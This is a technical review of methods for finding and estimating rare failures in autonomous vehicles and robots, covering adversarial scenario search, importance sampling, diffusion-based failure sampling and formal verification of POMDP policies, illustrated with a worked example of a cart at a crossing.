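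The risk function also depends only on the true state, not on what the system remembers. For the cart, it would assign a single value to a miss at the second look, although the table gives 0.1 in one case and 0.9 in the other. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use for systems that filter their estimates over time, as most trackers do. They also left false alarms out of the risk, because a false alarm didn't raise the chance of a collision in their model. On a motorway, a false alarm can cause a collision if a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and the lorry behind can't stop.

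### Using explanations to direct the search

A driving policy can also fail when the hazard is clearly visible. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching in the wrong lane. The policy kept its throttle slightly open and its steering almost straight, then braked fully in the last frame, when it was too late. A search over missed detections would not have covered this case. Do and colleagues argue that such a weakness can't be identified from the collision alone, since another policy might crash the same way because it noticed the car too late.

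Their method looks inside the policy to decide which scenarios to generate next:

1. The policy drives in a simulator, and an explanation method identifies the parts of each image that most influenced its commands.
2. A program scores each frame by how much of this influence came from irrelevant areas such as buildings, how uncertain the policy was, and how abruptly its commands changed.
3. A model that processes both images and text reviews the stretches with high scores, labels the driving as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and writes a diagnosis.
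4. A language model writes a new scenario meant to provoke the same weakness, by changing the road, the other vehicles or their timing. The program rejects or repairs scenarios that don't run, are physically impossible or break traffic rules.
5. The policy trains on the new scenarios, and the process starts again.

Any traffic infraction counted as a failure. Do and colleagues did not report how many failures the search found. They measured how often four driving policies completed a set of difficult scenarios after training on the output of different methods. The policies' average success rates were 22 to 37% beforehand and 86 to 93% after training with SPHINX. Training with two earlier methods, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, led to success rates of 42 to 54% and 58 to 70%, respectively. In both of these methods, language models write scenarios without examining the policy's internals.

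These numbers measure how useful the scenarios are for training, and they may favour SPHINX. The test set combined critical scenarios from all three methods, so a policy may have done well partly because it had trained on similar ones. The traffic-rule filter is also hard to interpret. Do and colleagues mention excluding a vehicle forced to drive the wrong way, but wrong-way drivers are one of their five test categories. A strict filter could also exclude cases like the crossing in Tempe.

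The approach also relies on the explanations being correct. In one sequence of 13 frames, hiding the areas the method had marked clearly changed the steering, while hiding random patches had almost no effect. This supports the explanations, but only for one short drive. All the driving took place in simulation, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in June 2026.

### Building tests from crash records

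Crash reports offer another way to decide what to simulate. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, started from 2,295 crashes that companies had reported to the US road safety regulator. They kept the 235 reports that had unredacted descriptions and in which both parties were going straight or turning left or right. They sorted these into 20 groups by road type, movements, whether there were roadworks, and the wording of the description. A language model then wrote one scenario for each group and revised it once to bring the vehicles closer together.

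The tested driver collided in 4 of the 20 scenarios before any revision. All four contained roadworks, although the language model had added them to one scenario by mistake. The driver often hit traffic cones and reacted to them less than to vehicles. The revision reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of the other 16 scenarios, left it unchanged in one and increased it in one.

Parashar and Fan did not compare this with random scenarios or another search, and they did not repeat the collisions with a real car. The driver used simple rules to follow a path and avoid obstacles, with no learned perception. They plan to generate visual conditions for camera-based policies in later work. The study mainly shows how crash records can supply situations a tester might not think of, which another search can then vary.

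The crash records are an imperfect source of test scenarios. Nine in ten crashes were left out, including every crash with a reversing vehicle. Where a description contained no useful details, the language model invented a plausible crash. Records can also suggest only failures that have already happened, so before October 2023 no crash report would have led a tester to simulate the pedestrian dragging in San Francisco.

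### Robots that act on camera images

Recent work on robots often tests vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) searches for scenes in which four such models fail to pick up an object in a simulator, varying which of seven objects is on the table, where it lies and how it is turned. The search begins by choosing scenes as different as possible from earlier ones. Once it has seen both successes and failures, it trains a statistical model to predict which new scenes will cause a failure and gradually gives these predictions more weight.

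One model, GR00T-N1.6, failed in 35.6% of the scenes in the baseline test and 65.3% of those in the new one, so the same number of tests found about 83% more failures. Kanwal and colleagues describe the gain as up to 29.7% more failures, but that figure is a difference in percentage points. The model was the same in both tests, so, as with ACAS X, the failure rate in the search isn't the rate to expect in use.

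A robot can also cause harm even when it completes its task. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) placed one hazardous or fragile object in a simulated scene without making the task impossible. It first recorded where the robot's arm usually moved, put the object there, and then shifted it towards the arm's path until the robot did something unsafe, such as hitting it. Within ten attempts, this produced unsafe behaviour in 64.9 to 95.5% of episodes, depending on the model. OpenVLA had the lowest rate, but it was also the weakest at ordinary tasks. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe, because a robot that can't carry out its task may never reach the hazard.

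Other searches change the objects themselves. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail, and tests the search on grasping, inserting parts and opening drawers.

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which changes in a robot arm's surroundings would make its grasping policy fail, without having to try each change first. They checked their predictions on a real arm. They chose twelve changes, including coloured lighting, a different table colour, a person standing nearby and a higher or lower table. An image-editing model applied each change to 100 real camera images, following a written instruction such as "add a person close to the table".

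To predict the effect, they compared the policy's internal representation of each edited image with its representations of normal training images. Both of their policies succeeded in about 65% of normal trials, so they set a threshold at which about 35% of normal images counted as unusual. If 60% of the images with blue lighting counted as unusual, they would predict a 40% success rate under that lighting.

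Majumdar and colleagues then ran more than 500 trials on the robot. On average, the predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Each measured rate came from only about 20 trials, so chance alone could produce an error of around 10 points. The predicted order of the twelve changes largely matched the real one, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 (1 is a perfect match). The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would lower success rates far more than having a person stand nearby. Changing the height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, although its training data had included objects in many positions on the table.

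The study did not compare its method with another search, and people chose the twelve changes in advance. Its predictions were still useful for repairing the policy. After further training with about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst, its success rate in those conditions rose to between two and seven times its previous level.

The method can't predict the effect of anything that leaves the image unchanged, such as a heavier object that looks the same. It also uses only the first image of each attempt, so it can't account for later problems, such as the arm blocking the camera's view of the object or the policy losing track of the target object.

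## How is the probability of a rare failure estimated?

The failure rate in an adversarial search doesn't show how often a system will fail in service, so testers have to estimate the failure probability separately.

The simplest way to estimate the probability of a rare failure is plain Monte Carlo simulation. The tester simulates runs with disturbances drawn at random from the disturbance model, then divides the number of failures by the number of runs. The estimate is right on average, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how many disturbances a run contains. But nearly every run is safe and adds almost no information. The standard error, as a fraction of the failure probability, is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means 100 million runs if the system fails once in a million runs.

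In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 failures of a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. The controller misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs, so they needed two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. Each run took about a fiftieth of a second. In a driving simulator that needs 30 seconds per run, the same number of runs would take about 1,900 years.

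Moss (2021) warns in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* that the estimated failure probability is often zero when there are too few runs. If a system fails on average twice in 100,000 runs and the tester can do only 50,000, the expected number of failures is one, and more than a third of such tests would find none.

### Drawing failures more often and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution q, called the proposal, under which failures are more common. Each failing run then counts with a weight that corrects for this:

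P(fail) ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}, with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

If the proposal q produces a failure path ten times as often as the disturbance model p would, each occurrence counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as every failure path that can occur under p can also occur under q. The proposal may leave out safe runs, because they add nothing to the sum.

Suppose a person is at the crossing, so the cart's failure probability is 0.028. The tester raises the probability that a look misses her from 0.1 to 0.5. Each of the eight possible sequences of looks now has a probability of 0.125, and half of them are failures. A particular run with one detection has a probability of 0.009 under the disturbance model, so its weight is 0.009 / 0.125 = 0.072. A run with three misses has a weight of 0.001 / 0.125 = 0.008. The average over the eight sequences is

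(3 × 0.072 + 0.008) / 8 = 0.028

This is the correct value, and it takes far fewer runs to estimate. In plain simulation, a run contributes either 0 or 1, and the variance per run is 0.028 × 0.972 ≈ 0.0272. With the proposal, a run contributes 0, 0.008 or 0.072, and the variance per run is 0.00117, about 23 times smaller. For a standard error equal to 10% of the value, the tester needs about 150 runs instead of 3,500.

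Raising the miss probability further helps only up to a point:

| Miss probability in the test | Runs that fail | Variance per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (plain simulation) | 2.8% | 0.0272 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.00117 |
| 2/3 | 74% | 0.00086 |
| 0.99 | 99.97% | 0.0240 |

At a sampled miss probability of 0.99, almost every run fails, yet the variance is nearly as high as in plain simulation. Most of these runs have three misses, which account for only 0.001 of the 0.028 failure probability. The rest comes from runs with one detection, which now make up about 3% of runs and have a weight of 0.92. In more than half of all 20-run tests, every run would have three misses. The tester would then estimate the failure probability at 0.001 and see no variation between runs to suggest that the estimate is wrong.

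The best proposal draws only failing runs, each in proportion to its probability under the disturbance model:

q*(x) = p(x) · 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} / P(fail)

For the cart, this proposal would assign probability 0.32 to each of the three paths with one detection and 0.04 to the path with three misses. Every run would have a weight of exactly 0.028, so the variance would be zero and a single run would give the answer. But using the formula requires knowing which runs fail and the value of P(fail), which is what the tester is trying to estimate. Practical methods therefore approximate the proposal from the runs they have already made.

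### Approaching failure in stages

The cross-entropy method, described in the survey by Corso and colleagues, chooses the proposal from a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions, and adjusts its parameters in rounds. In each round, the tester draws a batch of runs from the current proposal, weights each failure by p/q, and fits new parameters to the weighted failures for use in the next batch. For the cart, one round with plenty of runs would set the miss probability to 0.68, the share of looks that miss in failing runs, which is close to the best value in the table.

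If the first batch contains no failures, the tester has nothing to fit the proposal to. The usual remedy is to relax the definition of failure temporarily. The tester fits the proposal to, say, the 10% of runs with the smallest miss distance, draws a new batch, and repeats this until the threshold reaches the level of an actual failure.

The chosen family of distributions limits what the method can represent. A normal distribution has one peak, so if a system can fail in two very different ways, the proposal must either cover both and waste runs on the safe cases between them, or cover only one. Moss also warns that the method can get stuck at a local optimum.

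Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one run in ten brings a car within 10 metres of a pedestrian, one in ten of those brings it within 6 metres, and so on, until the sixth step is a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The tester starts with 1,000 plain runs and keeps the 100 that came closest. The tester then makes altered copies of these to produce the next 1,000 runs, rejecting any alteration that leaves the car farther from the pedestrian than the distance already reached. If the runs in each batch were independent, the six batches would give a standard error of about 23%. Plain simulation would need more than 18 million runs to match that. In practice, the error is larger because the copies resemble one another.

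Markov chain sampling uses an acceptance rule to keep the alterations from distorting how common each kind of run is. The tester makes a small random change to a run's disturbances, rejects it if the new run no longer qualifies, and otherwise accepts it with probability min(1, p(new) / p(old)). For the cart, changing one of three misses to a detection makes the run nine times as probable, so the tester always accepts that change and accepts the reverse one time in nine. After many changes, each failure path appears in proportion to its probability. These samples alone don't give the total failure probability, so splitting also counts how many runs pass each level. Small changes can't turn one kind of failure into another if every run in between is safe.

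Splitting on distance also doesn't account for the policy's memory, so it can drop a run in which the tracker has just lost a pedestrian 40 metres away and keep one in which the car safely passes someone 5 metres away.

### Systems that only pass or fail

Some simulators report whether a run failed but not how close a safe run came to failing, so a tester cannot rank the safe runs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had this problem with the reinforcement learning agents they tested in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. One agent kept a simulated human body standing. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, a typical final version fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough of its failures to learn from would have taken more runs than training it.

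Earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often during training. A neural network learned from the records of those failures to predict f(x), the chance of failure from a starting position x, taking the stage of training into account. The tester could choose only the starting position, and everything after it stayed random, so the same start could lead to failure in one run and not in another. The best proposal distribution then draws starts in proportion to p(x) · √f(x), where p(x) is the probability of start x in normal operation. If two starts are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to lead to a failure, the tester should draw it 10 times as often.

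Uesato and colleagues counted the runs needed to estimate the true failure probability to within a factor of three 95% of the time. Their method reduced this number from 11,000 to 750 for a simulated racing car, and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. The method assumes that the earlier versions fail in ways related to the final version's failures. If late training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, the predictor has no examples of the new one to learn from.

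In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) approximate the system with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that takes less computation to run. The model uses the results so far to predict the chance of failure for every possible input, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. Each round adds three tests: one where the model is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and one drawn from the predicted failure region. The first two choices favour likely inputs at first and give more weight to unlikely ones later. For a system that always responds the same way to the same input, the estimated failure probability is the total probability of the inputs for which the model predicts failure.

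Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, using images from a flight simulator. The inputs were the approach angle, usually close to 3 degrees, and the distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. Of 999 tests, 571 were failures, while plain simulation would have produced about 6. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058. They stress that this estimate depends largely on the assumed distribution of approaches, and the true value is unknown. They also said that an autonomous cargo aircraft project was using the method to supplement its certification work with the FAA.

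The estimate counts undiscovered failure regions as safe, so exploration is important. On an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a known answer, the full method had an error of 4% after 90 tests. Without the tests at the most uncertain points, the error was 25%.

The method has also worked on a small POMDP called LightDark, in which an agent can measure its position well only near a light. The tester chose only the agent's starting position, so runs from the same start could succeed or fail depending on the errors in the agent's observations. One kind of failure, in which the agent never decided to stop, occurred in 0.041% of runs with plain simulation and about 9% with Bayesian safety validation. But because the tester did not control the observation errors, the method could not make a rare sequence of errors more common.

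### Proposals that follow the run

The runway test had two inputs. A run of 200 steps with six sensor errors per step has 1,200, and the weight of such a run is a product over all its steps:

w = Πₜ p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

If the ratio at each step lies between 0.8 and 1.25, the product over 200 steps can range from about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ to 2 × 10¹⁹, so a few runs may determine the whole estimate.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network that takes the current state as input and outputs a normal distribution for the next disturbance. The disturbances can then be large at the few moments when they matter and ordinary at other times. The algorithm keeps a set of runs and uses the network to draw new ones. Each new run replaces an old one with a probability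 that depends on their weights and on how close each came to failure. The algorithm then trains the network to imitate the updated set. The final estimate uses all the runs drawn along the way.

One test concerned an F-16 autopilot that prevents collisions with the ground, with errors in its readings of orientation and rotation. Another concerned a pendulum that a controller keeps upright against random pushes, which can fall to the left or the right. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial. The table gives the average relative error over ten trials, so −0.54 means that the estimate was 54% too low:

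| Method | Pendulum | F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | −0.39 ± 0.99 | 0.39 ± 0.88 |
| Cross-entropy method | −0.54 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 1.75 |
| State-dependent proposal | −0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.06 ± 0.10 |

The reference values came from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, these contained only about 196 failures, so the reference is uncertain by about 7%. An error of 4% therefore can't be distinguished from zero. In the F-16 test, the proposal learned to increase the error in the observed roll angle just before the autopilot was due to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

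### What the policy remembers

The best disturbance at each step depends on what can still go wrong afterwards. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, prove that the ideal proposal has the form

q*(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

Here v(s) is the probability of failure from state s, and s′ is the state that follows disturbance x. The proposal multiplies the ordinary probability of each disturbance by the factor by which that disturbance changes the risk of future failure. The proof requires that the next state depend only on the present state and disturbance. For a policy with memory, this holds only if the state includes both the world and the policy's memory.

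For the cart with a person present, the probability of failure is 0.028 before the first look and 0.19 after a miss. The ideal miss probability at the first look is therefore 0.1 × 0.19 / 0.028 ≈ 0.68. After that, it depends on the earlier looks:

| Look | Earlier looks | Ideal miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | none | 0.68 |
| Second | one detection | 1 |
| Second | one miss | 0.53 |
| Third | one detection, one miss | 1 |
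| Third | two misses | 0.10 |

After two misses, the third look no longer matters, so the ideal proposal leaves it at its ordinary probability. A proposal that depends only on the state of the world must use the same probability here as after one detection and one miss. Its lowest possible variance is 0.00086, reached with a miss probability of about 2/3 at every look. A proposal that also depends on the results of earlier looks can reduce the variance to zero.

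Ignoring the memory makes the estimate less precise for a given number of runs, and can make it much less precise if a failure depends on a long series of errors. The estimate is still correct on average, because the weights correct for whatever the proposal draws. The network in the F-16 and pendulum tests takes only the current state as input, and its mathematical description assumes a policy that acts on the current observation alone. For a car with a tracker, a tester could add the tracker's contents to the network's input. If the tester can't access them, the tester can use the disturbances so far, as recurrent adversaries do in adaptive stress testing.

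Exact calculation of the failure probability becomes much harder when the system being tested has memory. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer's driving example divides each vehicle's situation into 900 states, so two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, and a computer can calculate the failure probability from each by working backwards from collisions. A tracker that stores whether it detected the other vehicle in each of the last five frames has 32 possible memory states, which raises the total to about 26 million. For scenes with five vehicles, the method calculates failure probabilities for pairs of vehicles and trains a network to combine the results.

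### Diffusion models trained on failures

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Most image generators work this way. Diffusion-based failure sampling, or DiFS, trains such a model to produce whole sequences of disturbances that make a system fail:

1. The tester simulates a batch of runs from the disturbance model and records the robustness of each, the margin by which it avoided failure.
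2. The diffusion model learns to generate disturbances for a requested robustness.
3. The tester requests values between the current threshold and failure, simulates the resulting disturbances and records their actual robustness.
4. The threshold moves down so that the most dangerous 30 to 50% of the new runs fall below it.
5. The model trains on all runs so far that meet the threshold, and the process repeats from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

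Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues tested DiFS on the F-16 autopilot, with 1,200 sensor errors per run and a limit of 100,000 runs. In plain simulation, about one run in 9,000 failed. After training, 69% of the runs from DiFS failed, compared with 42% for the cross-entropy method and 41% for adaptive stress testing.

They also measured coverage, the share of 1,000 failures from plain simulation that had at least one of a method's samples nearby. Coverage was 98% for DiFS, 34% for the cross-entropy method and 0.2% for adaptive stress testing, which isn't meant to cover all the failures.

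DiFS produces a set of failures, but the experiments did not include estimating a failure probability from them. That would require q(x), the probability of each sequence under the diffusion model, to calculate the weights. Checking coverage also required plain simulation, which DiFS is meant to replace, so a tester could not repeat the check on a much safer system, where plain simulation would find too few failures.

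### A commercial truck

Most studies of these methods use simple driving policies. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) tested the planner of an autonomous truck from Torc Robotics, which also supported the study. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the adversary added errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. A standard simple driver model crashed in 40% of plain runs, while the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000.

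Warner and colleagues trained adaptive stress testing and DiFS for 1,000 runs each, then evaluated 300 runs from each. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of its runs, at a computing cost of about 2 cents per collision. DiFS caused collisions in 3.1%, at about 52 cents each. But the errors DiFS used were much more probable under the noise model than those adaptive stress testing used, and about as probable as those in ordinary runs. Its failures were also more varied, while the collisions from adaptive stress testing tended to follow one pattern. The original DiFS experiments used 50 to 100 times as many training runs, so DiFS may be able to exceed 3.1% on this planner with more training.

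Four of the nine collisions that DiFS found would have required the truck to brake harder than it could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. DiFS also produced ten near misses.

The study doesn't give a failure probability, and its noise model would make one hard to interpret. The model describes the largest errors that a requirement allows a sensor to have, and it has not been fitted to a real sensor. Warner and colleagues argue that a truck whose sensor meets the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. This follows only if the sensor's errors also change over time in a similar way to the simulated ones. The collisions happened only when errors kept shifting the other vehicle's apparent position to the left. Such a series is extremely unlikely if errors at successive steps are independent, but a slightly misaligned sensor could produce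 one on every journey while each error stays within the limit.

### Confident underestimates

The main danger in importance sampling is a proposal that never generates some of the failures. In the variant where 5% of people stay hidden during all three looks, the cart fails with probability 0.058 when a person is present. If a tester raises the miss probability of each look to 0.5 but never simulates a hidden person, half of the runs fail and the results vary little, but the estimate converges to 0.008, less than a seventh of the true value.

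This proposal violates the condition that every failure path must be possible, but a proposal that satisfies the condition can still give a misleading estimate. If it hides one person in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no hidden person, in which case the estimate is again about 0.008. If a hidden person does appear, that run has a weight of 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500 and raises the estimate above 0.5. The average over many such tests would be correct, but a tester usually runs only one.

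A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted failures would be as informative as the weighted ones:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

A low effective sample size indicates that a few runs dominate the estimate. For the original cart, 1,000 runs with a miss probability of 0.5 give an effective sample size of about 400. In the variant, the proposal that never hides anyone gives about 390. The formula uses only the failures that occurred, so its result doesn't show whether any are missing.

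The average weight of all runs, including the safe ones, should be close to 1. In the variant, it would be 0.95 because 5% of the real cases never occur in the test. But with 1,000 runs, chance alone moves this average by about 0.07. If the missing failures had a probability of one in a million, the shortfall would be far too small to notice.

Repeating the whole procedure doesn't reveal an error that occurs every time. In the pendulum test, the cross-entropy method found only the falls to one side, so it missed about half of the failure probability. Its ten trials agreed closely, so without the reference value from 10 million plain runs, the estimate would have seemed accurate.

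Uesato and colleagues argue that their proposal distribution must cover the failures well, since the variance would otherwise be enormous. They could check this against reference values from millions of plain runs. Without such a reference, a tester can only measure the variance among the runs drawn, which stays small until a failure that the proposal rarely samples turns up. They acknowledge that when coverage is poor and samples are limited, the method would often underestimate the risk. They suggest also running plain simulation in parallel and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the computation.

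Testers can also draw a fixed share of the runs from the disturbance model. If the share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10. For the cart with hidden people, 100 of 1,000 runs would then be plain, and about five of those would include a hidden person, which is enough to reveal the problem. Neither safeguard helps against a neglected failure with a probability of one in a million, because plain runs would almost certainly miss it too.

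A more targeted check uses failures from other sources, such as a separate search or crash records. The tester calculates q(x), the probability of each known failure under the proposal. If q(x) is far below p(x) for one of them, the proposal undersamples that region and needs to change. This check doesn't require the failure to occur by chance during the test, but someone must already have found it.

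## What can formal verification prove about a policy that acts on observations?

Formal verification accounts for every run of a model, so it can't miss a failure by chance, whereas an estimate from sampled runs can leave out a whole class of failures without any sign. It requires a complete model of the system and its surroundings, including how observations arise, and a policy whose memory the model can describe.

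### Finding a policy and checking one

The undecidable problem for POMDPs is finding a policy, although newcomers often conclude that verifying one is impossible too. As Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) recall in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy keeps the system safe forever with a probability above a given threshold, such as 0.99. The proof dates from 1999 and builds on an older result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. No algorithm can always tell whether some string makes such a machine succeed often enough, and a policy that learns nothing from its observations is just a string of actions.

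Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy beats the threshold, then a policy with finite memory does too. A computer could therefore check finite-state controllers one by one, starting with the smallest. This search will find a good enough controller if one exists, but otherwise it never ends, so no one can tell from an unfinished search whether such a controller exists.

The time each check takes grows only polynomially with the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. A tester usually has a finished policy to examine, so the undecidable problem doesn't arise.

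An algorithm can also decide whether there is a policy that succeeds with probability 1. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) relies on this. The answer depends only on which states are possible, not on how probable each one is, so the algorithm considers finitely many sets of states instead of infinitely many beliefs. The policy has to work for every state in the set. If two states look alike and the right action in one is fatal in the other, no policy is certain to succeed, even if a system that could see the state would be safe in both. For the cart at the crossing, both "person" and "nobody" remain possible whatever the sensor reports, so only a cart that always brakes is safe with probability 1. With a noisy sensor, it is usually more useful to ask how large the failure probability is.

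### The cart as a Markov chain

Fixing the policy removes every choice from the model. Let s be the state of the world and n the controller's memory setting. The pair (s, n) contains everything that influences the next step, so the pairs form an ordinary Markov chain, a process that moves at random between conditions with probabilities that depend only on the present one. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write its transition probabilities as

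T(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a)

Here z is the observation in state s, δ(a | n, z) is the probability that the controller chooses action a, and η(n′ | n, z) is the probability that its memory changes from n to n′. The formula assumes that the state determines the observation, which a modeller can always ensure by including the sensor's error in the state.

Let v(s, n) be the probability that a run from the pair (s, n) ends in failure. It is 1 if the failure has already happened and 0 if it can no longer happen. For every other pair, it is the average over the pairs that can follow:

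v(s, n) = Σ T(s′, n′ | s, n) · v(s′, n′)

This gives one linear equation for each pair, and a computer can solve them together.

For the cart, suppose that a person is present. The memory holds the number of looks so far and the number of detections. Each look detects the person with probability 0.9, so the equations are short, and one can solve them by working backwards from the third look:

| Looks | Detections | Calculation | Failure probability |
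|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 or 1 | the cart drives on | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | the cart brakes | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19 | 0.028 |

The result is exactly 0.028, with no sampling error. If a requirement limits the cart's probability of failure to 0.03 when a person is present, this calculation proves that the model meets it.

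The method also scales better than listing runs, because it merges runs that have the same number of looks and detections. With up to twenty looks, there are about two million runs but only 231 combinations of looks and detections. Pairing each combination with each of two states of the world gives 462 pairs.

The equations also cover runs that can last arbitrarily long. Suppose another cart looks twice at a time. It brakes after two detections, drives on after two misses, and looks twice more after one of each. With a person present, these outcomes have probabilities of 0.81, 0.01 and 0.18. The failure probability x therefore satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.18x, which gives x = 0.01 / 0.82 ≈ 0.0122.

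The proof for the original cart is correct, but only for the sensor in the model. If 5% of people stay hidden during all three looks, the same method gives 0.058 and the requirement fails. Even without hidden people, the requirement holds only if the probability of a miss is at most about 0.1036. Reliably distinguishing that from 0.1 would take tens of thousands of independent test images.

A modeller who doesn't know a probability exactly can specify a range instead. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a children's cooperative board game in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on Storm, an open-source program that builds models of this kind and solves their equations. With a fair die, the best strategy wins the game with probability 0.63. If each face may have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, the probability of winning can be anywhere from 0.43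 to 0.80. For the cart, a miss probability between 0.08 and 0.12 gives a failure probability between 0.018 and 0.040, so the requirement would remain unproved.

### Beliefs without end

The equations need a finite list of memory settings, and a policy that acts on its belief may not have one. For the original cart, one detection and one miss cancel out in the odds. If the false alarm rate were 0.12 instead of 0.1, a detection would multiply the odds by 7.5 and a miss would divide them by 8.8. One of each would then leave 85% of the original odds, and a cart that kept looking could keep reaching new beliefs forever.

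Model checkers such as Storm therefore explore beliefs only up to a limit. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) obtains an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state by assuming that every unexplored belief leads straight to one. For a fixed policy, assuming that unexplored beliefs never lead to a bad state gives a lower bound.

The cart that looks in pairs shows how such bounds tighten, although its exact failure probability is already known. After two rounds, the explored failures have a total probability of 0.0118, and runs with a total probability of 0.0324 remain undecided, so the failure probability lies between 0.0118 and 0.0442. After four rounds, it lies between 0.0122 and 0.0132. This is enough to prove that the cart meets a requirement of at most 0.03, even though some runs are still undecided.

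Storm and PRISM, an older model checker, also use finite sets of beliefs to bound what the best possible policy could achieve. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that both can compute an optimistic bound on a grid of beliefs. For the pessimistic bound, Storm follows beliefs from the start of the run and uses an estimated value where it stops. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) adds a step called clipping, which replaces a belief with a nearby one on a grid and counts the difference against the policy.

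The two bounds can be very close. Volk and colleagues changed the board game so that somebody secretly removes fruit before the start and the players can't see how much is left. The model has more than 20,000 states, yet Storm's upper and lower bounds on the best winning probability both begin with 0.65986. Players who could see everything would win with probability 0.66574, so the missing information lowers their chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points.

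This approach fails on other problems. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on a robot that must avoid holes in a grid indefinitely and can't tell the safe cells apart. On grids of only 25 cells, Storm explored nearly 18 million beliefs but could still guarantee only that the probability of staying safe was at least 0, which is true of every problem. It had no safe policy to use where the exploration stopped. PAYNT, a tool that tries out small finite-state controllers, took a few thousandths of a second to find controllers with a single memory setting that stayed safe with a probability above 0.5.

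### Proofs about recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network stores its memory as a list of real numbers, so the memory too can take infinitely many values. Verifiers often bound it with a box, which gives each number its own range. The box contains every memory the network can reach, but it can also contain combinations of numbers that never occur.

For example, the cart's rule amounts to braking when detections outnumber misses. After three looks, each count lies between 0 and 3. A box defined only by these two ranges includes a memory with three detections and three misses, which three looks can't produce. With that memory, the cart would drive on despite three detections. A verifier that relied on the box would therefore report a failure that can't occur in any run.

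In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) examine what share of the memories that can really occur leads to an undesired action for a given observation. They prove that calculating this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their method, RNN-ProVe, instead trains a classifier to recognise memories that can occur, samples from those and estimates the share to within a chosen error at a chosen confidence.

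This makes verification depend on sampling again, though with a stated error, and the estimate also depends on a trained classifier. The share is a volume, so it gives the same weight to a memory that arises on every journey as to one that arises once a year, and is therefore not the probability that a run fails.

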